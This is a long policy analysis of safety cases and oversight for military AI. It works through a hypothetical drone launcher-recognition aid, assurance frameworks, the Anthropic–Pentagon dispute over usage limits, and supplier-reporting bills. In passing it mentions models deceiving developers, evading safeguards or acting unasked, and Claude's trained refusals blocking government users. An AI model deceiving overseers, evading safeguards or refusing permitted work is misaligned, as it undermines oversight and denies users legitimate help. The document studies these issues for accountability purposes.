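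Operator judgement takes more work to test. To support the figure of 98 in 100 with 95% confidence, testers must show analysts 149 wrong boxes that the aid actually produced, and the analysts must reject every one. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, collecting that many would require video of about 15,000 vehicles, which is feasible. The radar check is much harder to test, because it has to be tested on the few wrong boxes that have already fooled an analyst. Testers would need at least 29 of these, and at two per 100 they would have to collect about 1,450 wrong boxes to find them. They will be tempted to test the radar on all wrong boxes instead and assume that the ones that fool analysts are no harder for radar. That assumption is the strongest reason to doubt this sub-claim, since steel gas cylinders may look like missile tubes on radar too. If the radar stopped only half of the wrong boxes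 that fool analysts, the fleet would cause 20 wrongful strikes a year.

Even good results in exercises may not carry over to war. Habli and colleagues note that people can hesitate to disagree with an AI system if their organisation makes disagreement feel unsafe. An analyst who keeps rejecting the system's boxes during an offensive may face that pressure. The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research calls human confirmation a "sticking plaster" in the title of its *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL)*.

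For deception, a red team can show how the aid copes with inflatable launchers, netting and painted patterns that the army already knows about. The strongest doubt is that the opponent will invent something else. *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by British defence researchers, calls deliberate deception of an AI system by an opponent an open research question, and adds that the opponent might use its own AI to run the deception. No army could honestly support the sub-claim as the table words it.

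The sub-claim about behaviour after a lost link has the strongest support. That behaviour depends on conventional code, which engineers can trace to its requirements and test by cutting a cable thousands of times in a laboratory. Partial failures cause the most doubt. If the link delays the video by four seconds without breaking, a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour will have moved about 55 metres from its box, so the aid should check the time stamp on every frame. Switching the aid off also carries a risk, because troops who depend on it may stop finding launchers, so the army needs analysts who still practise without it.

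Digital signatures can prove which version each drone is running. It is less certain that the repeat tests are good enough, because testers mostly look for faults they already know. Suppose version 5 stops drawing boxes around gas lorries by mistake and starts drawing them around tractors with long trailers. Its false-alarm rate might stay the same, but nobody would know whether analysts reject tractors as reliably as they rejected lorries. Testers should compare the kinds of mistake each version makes as well as the number, and repeat the trial with analysts when the kinds change.

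An army could meet all five sub-claims and still kill people by mistake. None of them covers an outdated list of military depots, for example, although old maps led to the Minab school strike. To address this gap, the sample argument by Feakins and colleagues includes a separate item on whether the list of hazardous behaviours is complete and relevant. For the launcher aid, engineers could support such a claim with accident records from similar systems and interviews with analysts. They can never prove that the list is complete, so the safety case should always state this doubt.

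### A process for building the case

The most detailed public American proposal for this kind of work is *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The paper begins by criticising the use of separate offices, each with its own vocabulary, to review safety, cybersecurity, performance and ethics. A security team may attack a robot's software without trying manipulated images, while a safety board checks the robot's mechanical parts. Both may then approve the robot without discovering that a printed pattern can make it swerve. Separate reviews also waste time, because developers repeat tests and write several versions of the same report.

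Their remedy is a single argument under one top claim. Within its defined scope, the system must "achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". This claim covers usefulness as well as safety, so an aid that never drew a box around anything would fail it. Harm is defined to include damage to the mission, so missing a launcher counts as harm, as does killing a lorry driver.

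The work has three phases. In the first, the developer starts an assurance plan and describes the military need, the system and its foreseeable misuse. For the launcher aid, foreseeable misuse would include analysts using it to look for artillery. The developer then documents the AI components and how people will interact with them, writes the claims, and decides what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will judge it. In the plan, the developer also assigns the work and sets rules for monitoring the system in service.

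During the second phase, the developer plans a test, runs it, analyses the results, fixes faults and checks that the fixes work, repeating this cycle as needed. Early rounds can be exploratory, but later ones should use realistic conditions. Reviewers then examine the argument, and someone with authority accepts it or sends it back.

The third phase lasts as long as the system is in use. The people responsible must monitor performance, collect reports from operators, control versions and investigate incidents. They reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when they find an unanticipated risk. If a commander used the launcher aid outside its approved scope, the assurance would no longer apply.

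Deciding before testing what evidence will be needed is the framework's most useful feature. If the army specifies in advance that it needs 149 rejected boxes, nobody can declare 60 sufficient after a disappointing exercise. But the framework sets no such numbers and no limits on risk or performance. It also prescribes no test methods and assigns no roles, and Kapusta and colleagues concede that practical use will require more detail. They call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the argument for it. That confidence can be misplaced, as it was among the organisations behind the Nimrod safety case.

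*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets a stricter standard, requiring good reasons to believe that harmful behaviour will be very rare, for example no more than once in a million demands. If the launcher aid only just met the limits in the table, about 40 in every million ordinary vehicles it examined would get past the program, the analyst and the radar, leaving only the officer's judgement to prevent a strike on them. By this standard, the army could not call the aid assured.

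### From the model to the whole system

Habli and colleagues at the University of York developed an argument structure called BIG, for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers safety together with privacy, fairness and human autonomy, with an explanation of any trade-off between them. An integrated argument connects the technical evidence to its social and ethical setting. A grounded argument starts from established safety practice, such as identifying hazards and matching the effort to the risk.

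The BIG argument has four parts, and the launcher aid would need at least three of them. In the ethics argument, the army would explain why it considers the trade-offs justified and who has accepted them. The system argument would cover the drone, the analyst, the officer, the radar and the hazards that arise from their interactions. A third argument would cover the recognition program, including its training and test data. If the army also had a language model summarise the day's detections, it would need the fourth argument, which covers general-purpose models and the safeguards around them.

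The BIG paper illustrates how the parts connect with the example of a hospital that uses AI to suggest treatment for sepsis. Doctors worry that it will recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high, so engineers add a training rule that penalises the program for such advice. For the launcher aid, the hazard of a strike on a gas lorry would lead to a limit on false alarms for vehicles with long loads, which would in turn require enough of these vehicles in the training and test videos. If an auditor found only three gas lorries in the test videos, they could use the argument to trace the shortage to the hazard the army had failed to control.

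The ethics part is harder to transfer. Habli and colleagues want the people affected, or their representatives, to understand and accept the trade-offs. A hospital can ask patients, but an army cannot consult lorry drivers in enemy territory. It could ask lawyers, aid organisations or an ombudsman to argue on the drivers' behalf, though none of them could consent for the drivers.

Developers of frontier models also make safety cases, but mostly narrower ones. They argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent it from doing harm, or that its goals are aligned with its developers' intentions. Feakins and colleagues, also at York, published the most detailed criticism of this work in 2026. They object that developers usually begin the argument after building the model, then justify release by showing that tests found no serious problem. Manufacturers test aircraft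 engines against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design.

They also found weaknesses in the arguments. One published example claims that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, but does not explain why that evidence is enough. Another proposal would turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, although the main reason for using safety cases is that they can be adapted to each system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) likewise describes some frontier work as surprisingly far from the usual order in safety engineering, in which engineers list the hazards first and build the argument around them.

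Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case around two hazardous events, a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a model deceiving its developers about its aims. To guard against the first, the developer would remove relevant material from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then restrict and monitor access. Each measure needs its own evidence, and a named person accepts the risk that remains.

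The critics may underrate how different general-purpose models are. A developer cannot list the hazards of uses its customers have not yet thought of, so tests of dangerous abilities may be the best place to start. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that existing evaluations are rigorous and that some frontier papers discuss the whole life of a model. Another critic, Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. The York researchers reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

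For an army, the criticism is clearly right on one point. Evidence that a language model cannot help build a biological weapon does not show whether the model will mistake a clinic for a command post. The army knows the task, so it has to write the argument about that task itself.

Safety engineers disagree about whether that argument should cover deliberate attacks. Feakins and colleagues note that safety and security cases have historically been separate, especially in defence, and that a "national security safety case" would surprise many safety engineers. Braun and colleagues think safety engineering must cover malicious action. Their approach is better for the launcher aid, because a mistake could kill the lorry driver whether it came from an enemy decoy or a programming fault. Specialists can still write the security evidence separately, as long as someone checks how it affects the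 top claim.

### British rules and the missing methods

JSP 936, the British directive on military AI, already requires teams to include AI-specific risks in the wider safety case for their equipment, according to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) examined how teams could put the directive's first part into practice. They carried out a structured interpretive review, working through the text to consider what each requirement would demand of a project. They grouped the difficulties into eight areas, including judging whether evidence and argument are adequate, managing the evidence, interaction between people and AI, and ethics. They concluded that JSP 936 is a sound basis for governance, but that teams need better methods, more guidance and organisations with the right skills. A review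 of the text can identify where teams are likely to struggle, but it cannot measure how many do.

Judging whether a safety case is adequate is difficult outside defence too. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops about industrial machinery, found no agreed objective criteria for accepting one. Two auditors should ideally reach the same verdict, but with the launcher aid, one might accept an exercise with 149 wrong boxes as proof of operator judgement, while the other might insist on data from a real war. Auditors also need to understand both safety engineering and data science, and few people do. The Ministry of Defence could help by publishing several invented safety cases with its verdict on each, so that teams and auditors learn what it considers adequate.

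### Where the comparison with civil industry breaks down

An intelligent opponent is the most serious difference. Engineers can expect a valve in a power station to keep failing at the rate they have measured, but the rate at which decoys fool the aid can change as the opponent invents new ones. The army could therefore replace the claim that the aid resists deception with one it can test, namely that analysts will notice a new trick within two days and that commanders will then suspend the aid in that area. In an exercise, a red team would be free to invent tricks while umpires timed the response. If a new disguise raised the rate of wrongful strikes from four a year to 40, it would cause about 0.2 additional wrongful strikes in two days and six in two months.

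Shifting conditions are easier to handle, although armies, unlike airlines, often operate in places for which they have little data. The launcher aid could switch itself off when the video shows snow or dense traffic, so that keeping it within its operating context doesn't depend on everyone remembering the rules. The army can also build the safety case in modules. A move from desert to forest would require new evidence about recognition, operator judgement and decoys, but the argument about lost links could stay the same. If war breaks out somewhere unexpected and the army has no local evidence, it should use the aid only to suggest where an analyst might look, and base strikes on other sources.

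Under both the British and the American rules, defence officials approve software like the launcher aid, and no outside regulator can refuse it as one could refuse an oil platform. Without a regulator who can refuse approval, the people who write the safety case have little incentive to report their strongest doubts. This is a political problem, and the method could still work if a ministry gave the power of refusal to an office separate from the people who buy and use the system. Britain has already separated its military aviation regulator from those people. A minister could keep the right to overrule the office, but only in writing and with reasons.

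Frequent software changes also make the civil model harder to apply, because an airliner's critical software changes slowly. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that procurement rules designed for one fixed delivery do not suit software that should change weekly and AI models that should change daily. According to CSIS, Britain's Ministry of Defence still buys AI through a process designed for physical equipment.

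The army can manage monthly updates to the launcher aid if it divides the safety case. The hazards, operating limits and rules for updates would rarely change, while a computer could rerun the recognition tests overnight and insert the new results. Analysts would repeat their trial only when the kinds of mistake changed. This would not work as well for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and may take a different route each time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists repeatable behaviour, stable objectives and evidence that stays current among the assumptions that such agents challenge. If testers cannot expect the same behaviour twice, the safety case has to rely more on hard limits, such as never giving the agent access to the strike program.

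Braun and colleagues accept that the tolerable level of risk differs between peace and war, and a safety case can allow for this if it includes wartime limits set in advance. Suppose the radar check adds two minutes to each strike, and launchers that escape during those minutes fire on a town. A commander may ask to drop the check. The official can see from the safety case that this could raise the number of wrongful strikes from four a year to 40, and weigh that against the expected deaths in the town. The approval should also state who may relax the limit, for how long and over which area. An official under attack may still accept more wrongful strikes than anyone would have accepted in peacetime, and a safety case cannot prevent that.

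## What suppliers and the military must tell each other

To write a safety case, an army needs facts that only its supplier has. The company that built the launcher aid knows which videos it trained the aid on, which faults its engineers have found and what each update changed. The army knows where the drones fly, what analysts use the aid for and which strikes went wrong.

Suppose the supplier trained the aid on summer video that showed only three gas lorries, and the army then moves its drones to a motorway near a gas depot. Either side would see the danger if it knew both facts. If neither tells the other, they may first learn of the problem from a wrongful strike.

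Suppliers and the military both have reasons to withhold information. Suppliers have training data and methods that competitors would like to copy. Disclosing known faults could lose them a sale, help someone sue them, or show an opponent how to fool the system. Most of the military's evidence is secret, and few of the suppliers' engineers have a security clearance. Officers may also worry that a supplier will object if it learns how they use its product.

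Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with suppliers do not secure the rights to use it.

### What each side needs

The table lists what an assessor needs from a supplier. The last column covers NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026. Individual contracts may require more, but outsiders can rarely read them.

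| What the assessor needs | For the launcher aid | Does NSPM-11 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance, meaning where the training data came from | The cameras, regions and seasons in the videos, and the number of gas lorries | No |
| Evaluation results | Both error rates, the number of independent trials, and the tests that went badly | Agencies must test, but the supplier need not hand over its own results |
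| Known failures | Objects that the aid mistakes for launchers | No |
| Notice of changes | A description of each update before the drones receive it | Yes, if the change is material |
| Access for testing | A copy that army testers can run on secret video | Only by implication, because agencies must test |

The supplier needs information from the military to judge whether its tests still apply. It should know the camera, the terrain, the season and roughly what share of vehicles are launchers. It also needs examples of wrong boxes, and a warning if analysts start using the aid to look for artillery. NSPM-11 does not oblige agencies to provide any of this. It does tell them to partner with willing companies, but the aim is to protect the companies' technology from theft and attack. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises and sharing intelligence about threats.

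The army can tell the supplier a lot without revealing secrets. It could report that the false-alarm rate for vehicles with long loads has risen from 1% to 3%, without saying where. It could film similar lorries at home and send that video instead of the original. Army testers could also run the supplier's test program on the secret network and return only the scores. These methods give the supplier less information than the original video would, and a score alone may not reveal the cause of a fault.

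A supplier may learn little about how its model is used or performs in military hands. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic delivers the model but cannot see what military users ask it. One safeguard gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either. Anthropic said that, outside the negotiations over usage limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers, which is of little use to engineers looking for faults.

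### The dispute over Claude

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

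Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's proposed limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei wrote that the limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing how the department runs its operations. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

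Amodei (2026) repeated the refusal publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but described some uses as "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

Hegseth had told Anthropic two days earlier that its concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and demanded "full, unrestricted access" to its models for every lawful purpose.

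Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also accused the company of wanting a role in approving operations. Michael later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to respond.

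Michael's other complaint was that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted the model's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Suppliers who hear about this may ask fewer questions, but an assessor would want a supplier to speak up if it learned that someone was using its model for an untested task.

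### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and could not state any basis for expecting sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, or that the usage policy was only a contractual promise. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

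In April the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, and the majority found "ample support" for the exclusion (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply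 chain risk*).

The courts applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The one in Washington covers manipulation by "any person", which is easier to apply to an American company that openly describes its restrictions.

The two rulings also focus on different stages in a model's life. Anthropic cannot change a model the department already has, but it decides how the next one will behave. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a suitable version. An assessor should therefore treat a trained refusal like any other known limitation. The supplier should list the kinds of task the model may refuse, and testers should try them before a new version enters service.

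On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon may continue removing Claude from its systems.

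### Who may judge a model fit for a military use

The two sides were arguing about both reliability and authority. Tests could go a long way towards showing whether Claude can tell a launcher from a gas lorry without human help. The decision to accept the remaining risk belongs to officials who answer to a government and, through it, to voters. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare rested mainly on concerns about reliability. Its limit on surveillance also rested on a view of what the law ought to forbid, which tests cannot settle.

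A supplier's warning deserves weight because the supplier's engineers have seen the model fail. But they don't know the opponent, the safeguards around the model or what will happen if the military goes without it. The defence department knows those things but may know much less than the engineers about the model.

Under a sensible arrangement, the supplier would state in writing which uses it considers unsafe and provide the evidence. The military could still go ahead, but only after it had addressed the warning through its own tests and a named official had accepted the risk. A supplier that objected on principle could decline to sell. This would leave military decisions with the military while still making use of what the supplier knows, but it would work only if the military could test the model properly.

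### The Pentagon's terms for suppliers

The Department of War (2026) set out its position before the dispute became public, in an AI strategy dated 9 January. In it, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by a government software reseller, gives a 180-day deadline, which passed on 8 July. The strategy also requires officials to arrange deliveries so they can deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

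NSPM-11 followed in June. It directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable, degrade or, without approval, materially change a system that troops depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This extends to subcontractors. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year, for purposes such as testing or urgent operations, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

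The memorandum does not say what counts as a pattern of conduct, or whether a usage limit in a contract counts as a power to "prevent use". Nguyen and Horowitz read it as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit what the government does with their technology. A cautious supplier might then hesitate to warn that its model is unfit for some task, in case an official treats the warning as a limit. The government could remove that fear by stating that disclosing a fault never counts against a company.

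There is a strong case for most of these terms. A company that can switch off a system in wartime has a power that voters did not give it. If each of eight suppliers wrote its own usage limits, an officer would have to remember eight sets of rules on top of the law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The ban on unapproved changes is useful whatever one thinks of usage limits, because testers need to see updates before users do.

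The main criticism is that the department has claimed the sole right to judge AI without building the means to do so. Kane works in AI policy, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They support much of the drive to remove barriers, but report that the department relies on suppliers' own benchmarks, and that NSPM-11 neither names an office to check new systems nor funds the work. The January strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. They think the department is favouring suppliers who impose fewer limits at a time when it cannot verify what any supplier delivers.

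In army evaluations in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has closed since. Congress authorised a test environment, an evaluation team and a governance committee for military AI, but by August 2026 the defence department had missed its deadlines for setting up all three.

The department does check at least some of what it buys. The California court found it undisputed that the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, and that Anthropic does not supervise the tests. But the public record does not establish how thorough the tests are, and a full round that took three months could not finish within the strategy's 30 days.

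The department's own argument raises the same doubt. The court noted that the government's file contained no explanation of why such tests would miss hidden biases in Claude. If the tests would catch them, the department had less to fear from Anthropic. Otherwise, it cannot rely on the tests for other suppliers' models either. Trust in the supplier also matters, because a skilled saboteur could hide a fault from almost any test. But an honest supplier can still deliver a faulty model, and only testing and disclosure will reveal that.

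### Two bills on reporting by suppliers

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. The bill would require suppliers of frontier models to report certain incidents to the Pentagon. They would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights (the values that determine how a model behaves), foreign attempts to access the model, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised actions. The Pentagon would add this duty to new and existing contracts.

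The bill would also require written approval from an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior before the military uses AI to recommend targets. The approving official would have to ensure that the department had documented the system's known limitations and failure modes, as appropriate. The launcher aid would need this approval, but its supplier would not have to report incidents because the aid is not a frontier model. The army would therefore have to obtain the list of failures through its own contract.

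The bill would also ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as supervised defence of bases against incoming attacks, and restrict the use of AI to track or profile people in the United States. In the Anthropic dispute, the company had tried to set limits on the same two subjects by contract. Having Congress set them would answer the objection that a company should not make such rules, but not the objection that the military needs freedom in these areas.

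In October Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which deals only with suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. These companies would have to describe their security measures, who has access to the model weights and training, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. A supplier that releases a new version every two months would release at least one between certifications made 90 days apart.

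The October bill has the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines as the June bill, but its seven days start when the company discovers that the problem is material, so a company that is slow to reach that conclusion gains time. Under the June bill, the seven days start when the company discovers behaviour that official guidance lists, or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". Companies would find it harder to delay that start, and the October bill would be better if it used the same test.

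Both bills are mainly about theft, sabotage and dangerous behaviour, so an ordinary weakness, such as a tendency to confuse gas cylinders with missile tubes, might not count as a reportable incident. The June bill also requires reports only from the company to the government, so a supplier would still not learn which of its model's mistakes had contributed to a wrongful strike. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

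### Testing without exchanging secrets

A shared test facility could reduce how much each side has to reveal. The supplier would submit a model without its training data, and government testers would run it on secret video and return the error rates. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, some of which already handle classified work.

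Britain opened its AI Model Arena in March 2026. Its value to assessors will depend on whether the tests use realistic military data and whether suppliers learn enough to correct their models' faults. Any such facility must also limit repeat attempts. A supplier that can submit the launcher aid 50 times and see each score can tune it to the hidden videos without making it better at finding launchers elsewhere. Testers can prevent this by keeping some video for a single final test.

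## Reporting to legislators, auditors and inspectors who may see secrets

The army and its supplier can improve the launcher aid by sharing what they know, but both want it to stay in service. A cleared overseer, such as a legislative committee, an auditor or an inspector, is outside the operating chain and is allowed to see secret information. The overseer can check the army's claims about the aid without revealing to the opponent which netting hides a launcher.

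### Four ways to share secrets with an overseer

| Method | Who starts it | What officials must hand over | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report with a secret annex | The legislature, through a law that sets a date | Whatever the law lists, though officials usually decide what goes in the annex | Quote the public part, and question officials about the annex in private |
| Closed briefing | A committee that asks for one, or a law that requires one | Often only slides and spoken answers | Ask further questions, then change the budget or the law |
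| Inspector's right of access | The inspector | Any relevant record, unless a minister has the power to refuse | Compare the records with what officials say, and publish findings after a security check |
| Secure register | The legislature or the ministry, which decides what users or suppliers must enter | A fixed set of facts about each system or incident | Look for patterns, and choose what to inspect |

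A yearly report might reveal only that the army uses the launcher aid, and put the error rates in the annex. At a closed briefing, a colonel could tell a committee that analysts reject nearly every wrong box. An inspector could check that claim by counting in the logs how many wrong boxes analysts rejected. A register might show that two other units had already reported that the aid confuses gas lorries with launchers. The inspector is in the strongest position, because the other methods work only if officials know about a problem and mention it.

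Members of the US Congress are entitled by their office to see secret information without a clearance, but their staff need one. For the most sensitive programmes, officials may brief only a few senior members and exclude the staff.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress about autonomous weapons

After the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, its officials were "tight-lipped" about which weapons had been through senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Congress responded with section 1066 of the 2025 defence authorisation act, which requires the defence secretary to report to the defence committees by 31 December each year from 2025 to 2029 (AGORA, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*). Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those they did not approve, those that have received a waiver and those still under review.

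The report must be unclassified, but it may have a classified annex. The law requires the report to go to the committees but does not require anyone to publish it, so even the unclassified part might not become public.

The lists do not have to include test results, error rates or reasons for approval. They also leave out weapons that a service has judged exempt from senior review, so a Patriot battery defending an airbase would probably not appear. The launcher aid would probably not appear either, because an officer orders every strike, so a committee could read the whole report without learning that the army had bought it.

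Under Section 1061 of the 2026 act, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, the secretary must notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver and give the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The section also extends the yearly lists to cover legal reviews. Suppose the army obtains a waiver to connect the aid to armed drones. It could write that launchers now move every ten minutes, that the drones attack launchers without an operator, and that the waiver will last a year. This would satisfy the law, but the committees would not learn how often the aid mistakes a lorry for a launcher. The drones could also fly for a month before the committees received the notice.

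The secretary reports how long a waiver should last, but Basumallik and colleagues found that the law does not clearly require another notice if the department extends it. Each yearly report after the first covers only the time since the previous one, so an old waiver could continue for years without appearing in another report. The researchers suggest that Congress require an update at every extension, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

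The 2024 act already requires the department to brief the committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and to explain why it made the change. If the department had met its September 2026 deadline for the update, it would have had to brief them by early October, but members would still have learned of the change too late to influence it.

Little is known about compliance. The first report under section 1066 was due on 31 December 2025 and the second is due on 31 December 2026. The department had published no report or waiver notice by early December 2026, although the committees may have received one in private.

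Indirect evidence suggests that the department sends other reports late. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a committee draft of the 2027 defence act, would withhold a quarter of the research under secretary's travel money until the department submits a report on space-based missile defence that the 2024 act required. The section's title includes the words "further limitation", so Congress had probably tried something similar before. At least seven sections of the draft restrict officials' travel money. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

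### Senator Gallego's letter

Legislators can also ask questions before a rule changes. On 12 June 2026, a week after NSPM-11 ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to deaths among US troops, allies and civilians. The United States could also lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident, which would give opponents a reason to cause an accident by manipulating a badly tested weapon.

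He asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June:

- How would the new directive prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from an AI system's targeting recommendations?
- Had the department assessed whether opponents want to use such incidents to undermine American access to allied territory? If so, he wanted the assessment.
- How was the department balancing fast adoption against the risk of deliberate manipulation?
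- What safeguards protect civilians in countries that host US forces?
- Had allies received briefings about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often?
- Which staff deal with civilian harm, and does the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have any of its own?

The first question covers the launcher aid, which the yearly reports leave out. The second is the hardest to avoid because it is a request for a particular document, while officials could answer most of the others with general assurances. Gallego did not ask for an error rate, the number of trials or a draft of the directive, any of which would have given him more information about the risk of friendly fire.

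No reply had become public by early December 2026, though Hegseth may have answered privately. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. A senator acting alone cannot force the department to answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena or withhold money.

### The incident register proposed for 2027

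The yearly lists and waiver notices do not cover what happens after a weapon enters service. U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would create a central register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would cover AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so it would include the launcher aid. Units would have to report cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked the target. A wrong box that an analyst rejects could count.

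Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than wrongful strikes, so the army can detect a change in them sooner. The engineers estimated ten wrongful strikes a year by assuming that analysts accept one wrong box in 100, which implies about 1,000 wrong boxes a year, or 19 a week. If a new type of lorry doubled the number of wrong boxes, the register would receive about 38 reports a week, and the army could notice the change almost at once. Wrongful strikes would rise from ten a year to 20, but that increase could easily take six months to stand out from chance.

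Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to imitate aviation safety reporting as far as practicable. In American civil aviation, pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly. The bill would let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal, but the Pentagon would run the register itself, so an analyst might hesitate to report a mistake to the organisation that decides on promotions.

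Congress's defence committees would receive a classified briefing on trends and corrective action at least twice a year. Congress could not search the register itself, so the committees would depend on the department's summary. A separate report would cover autonomous weapons in development or in service. The Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate would add an annual report until 2037 on how the department applies the bill's rules on approval and testing. The bill does not list what the report must contain, so a single page with little information might meet the requirement.

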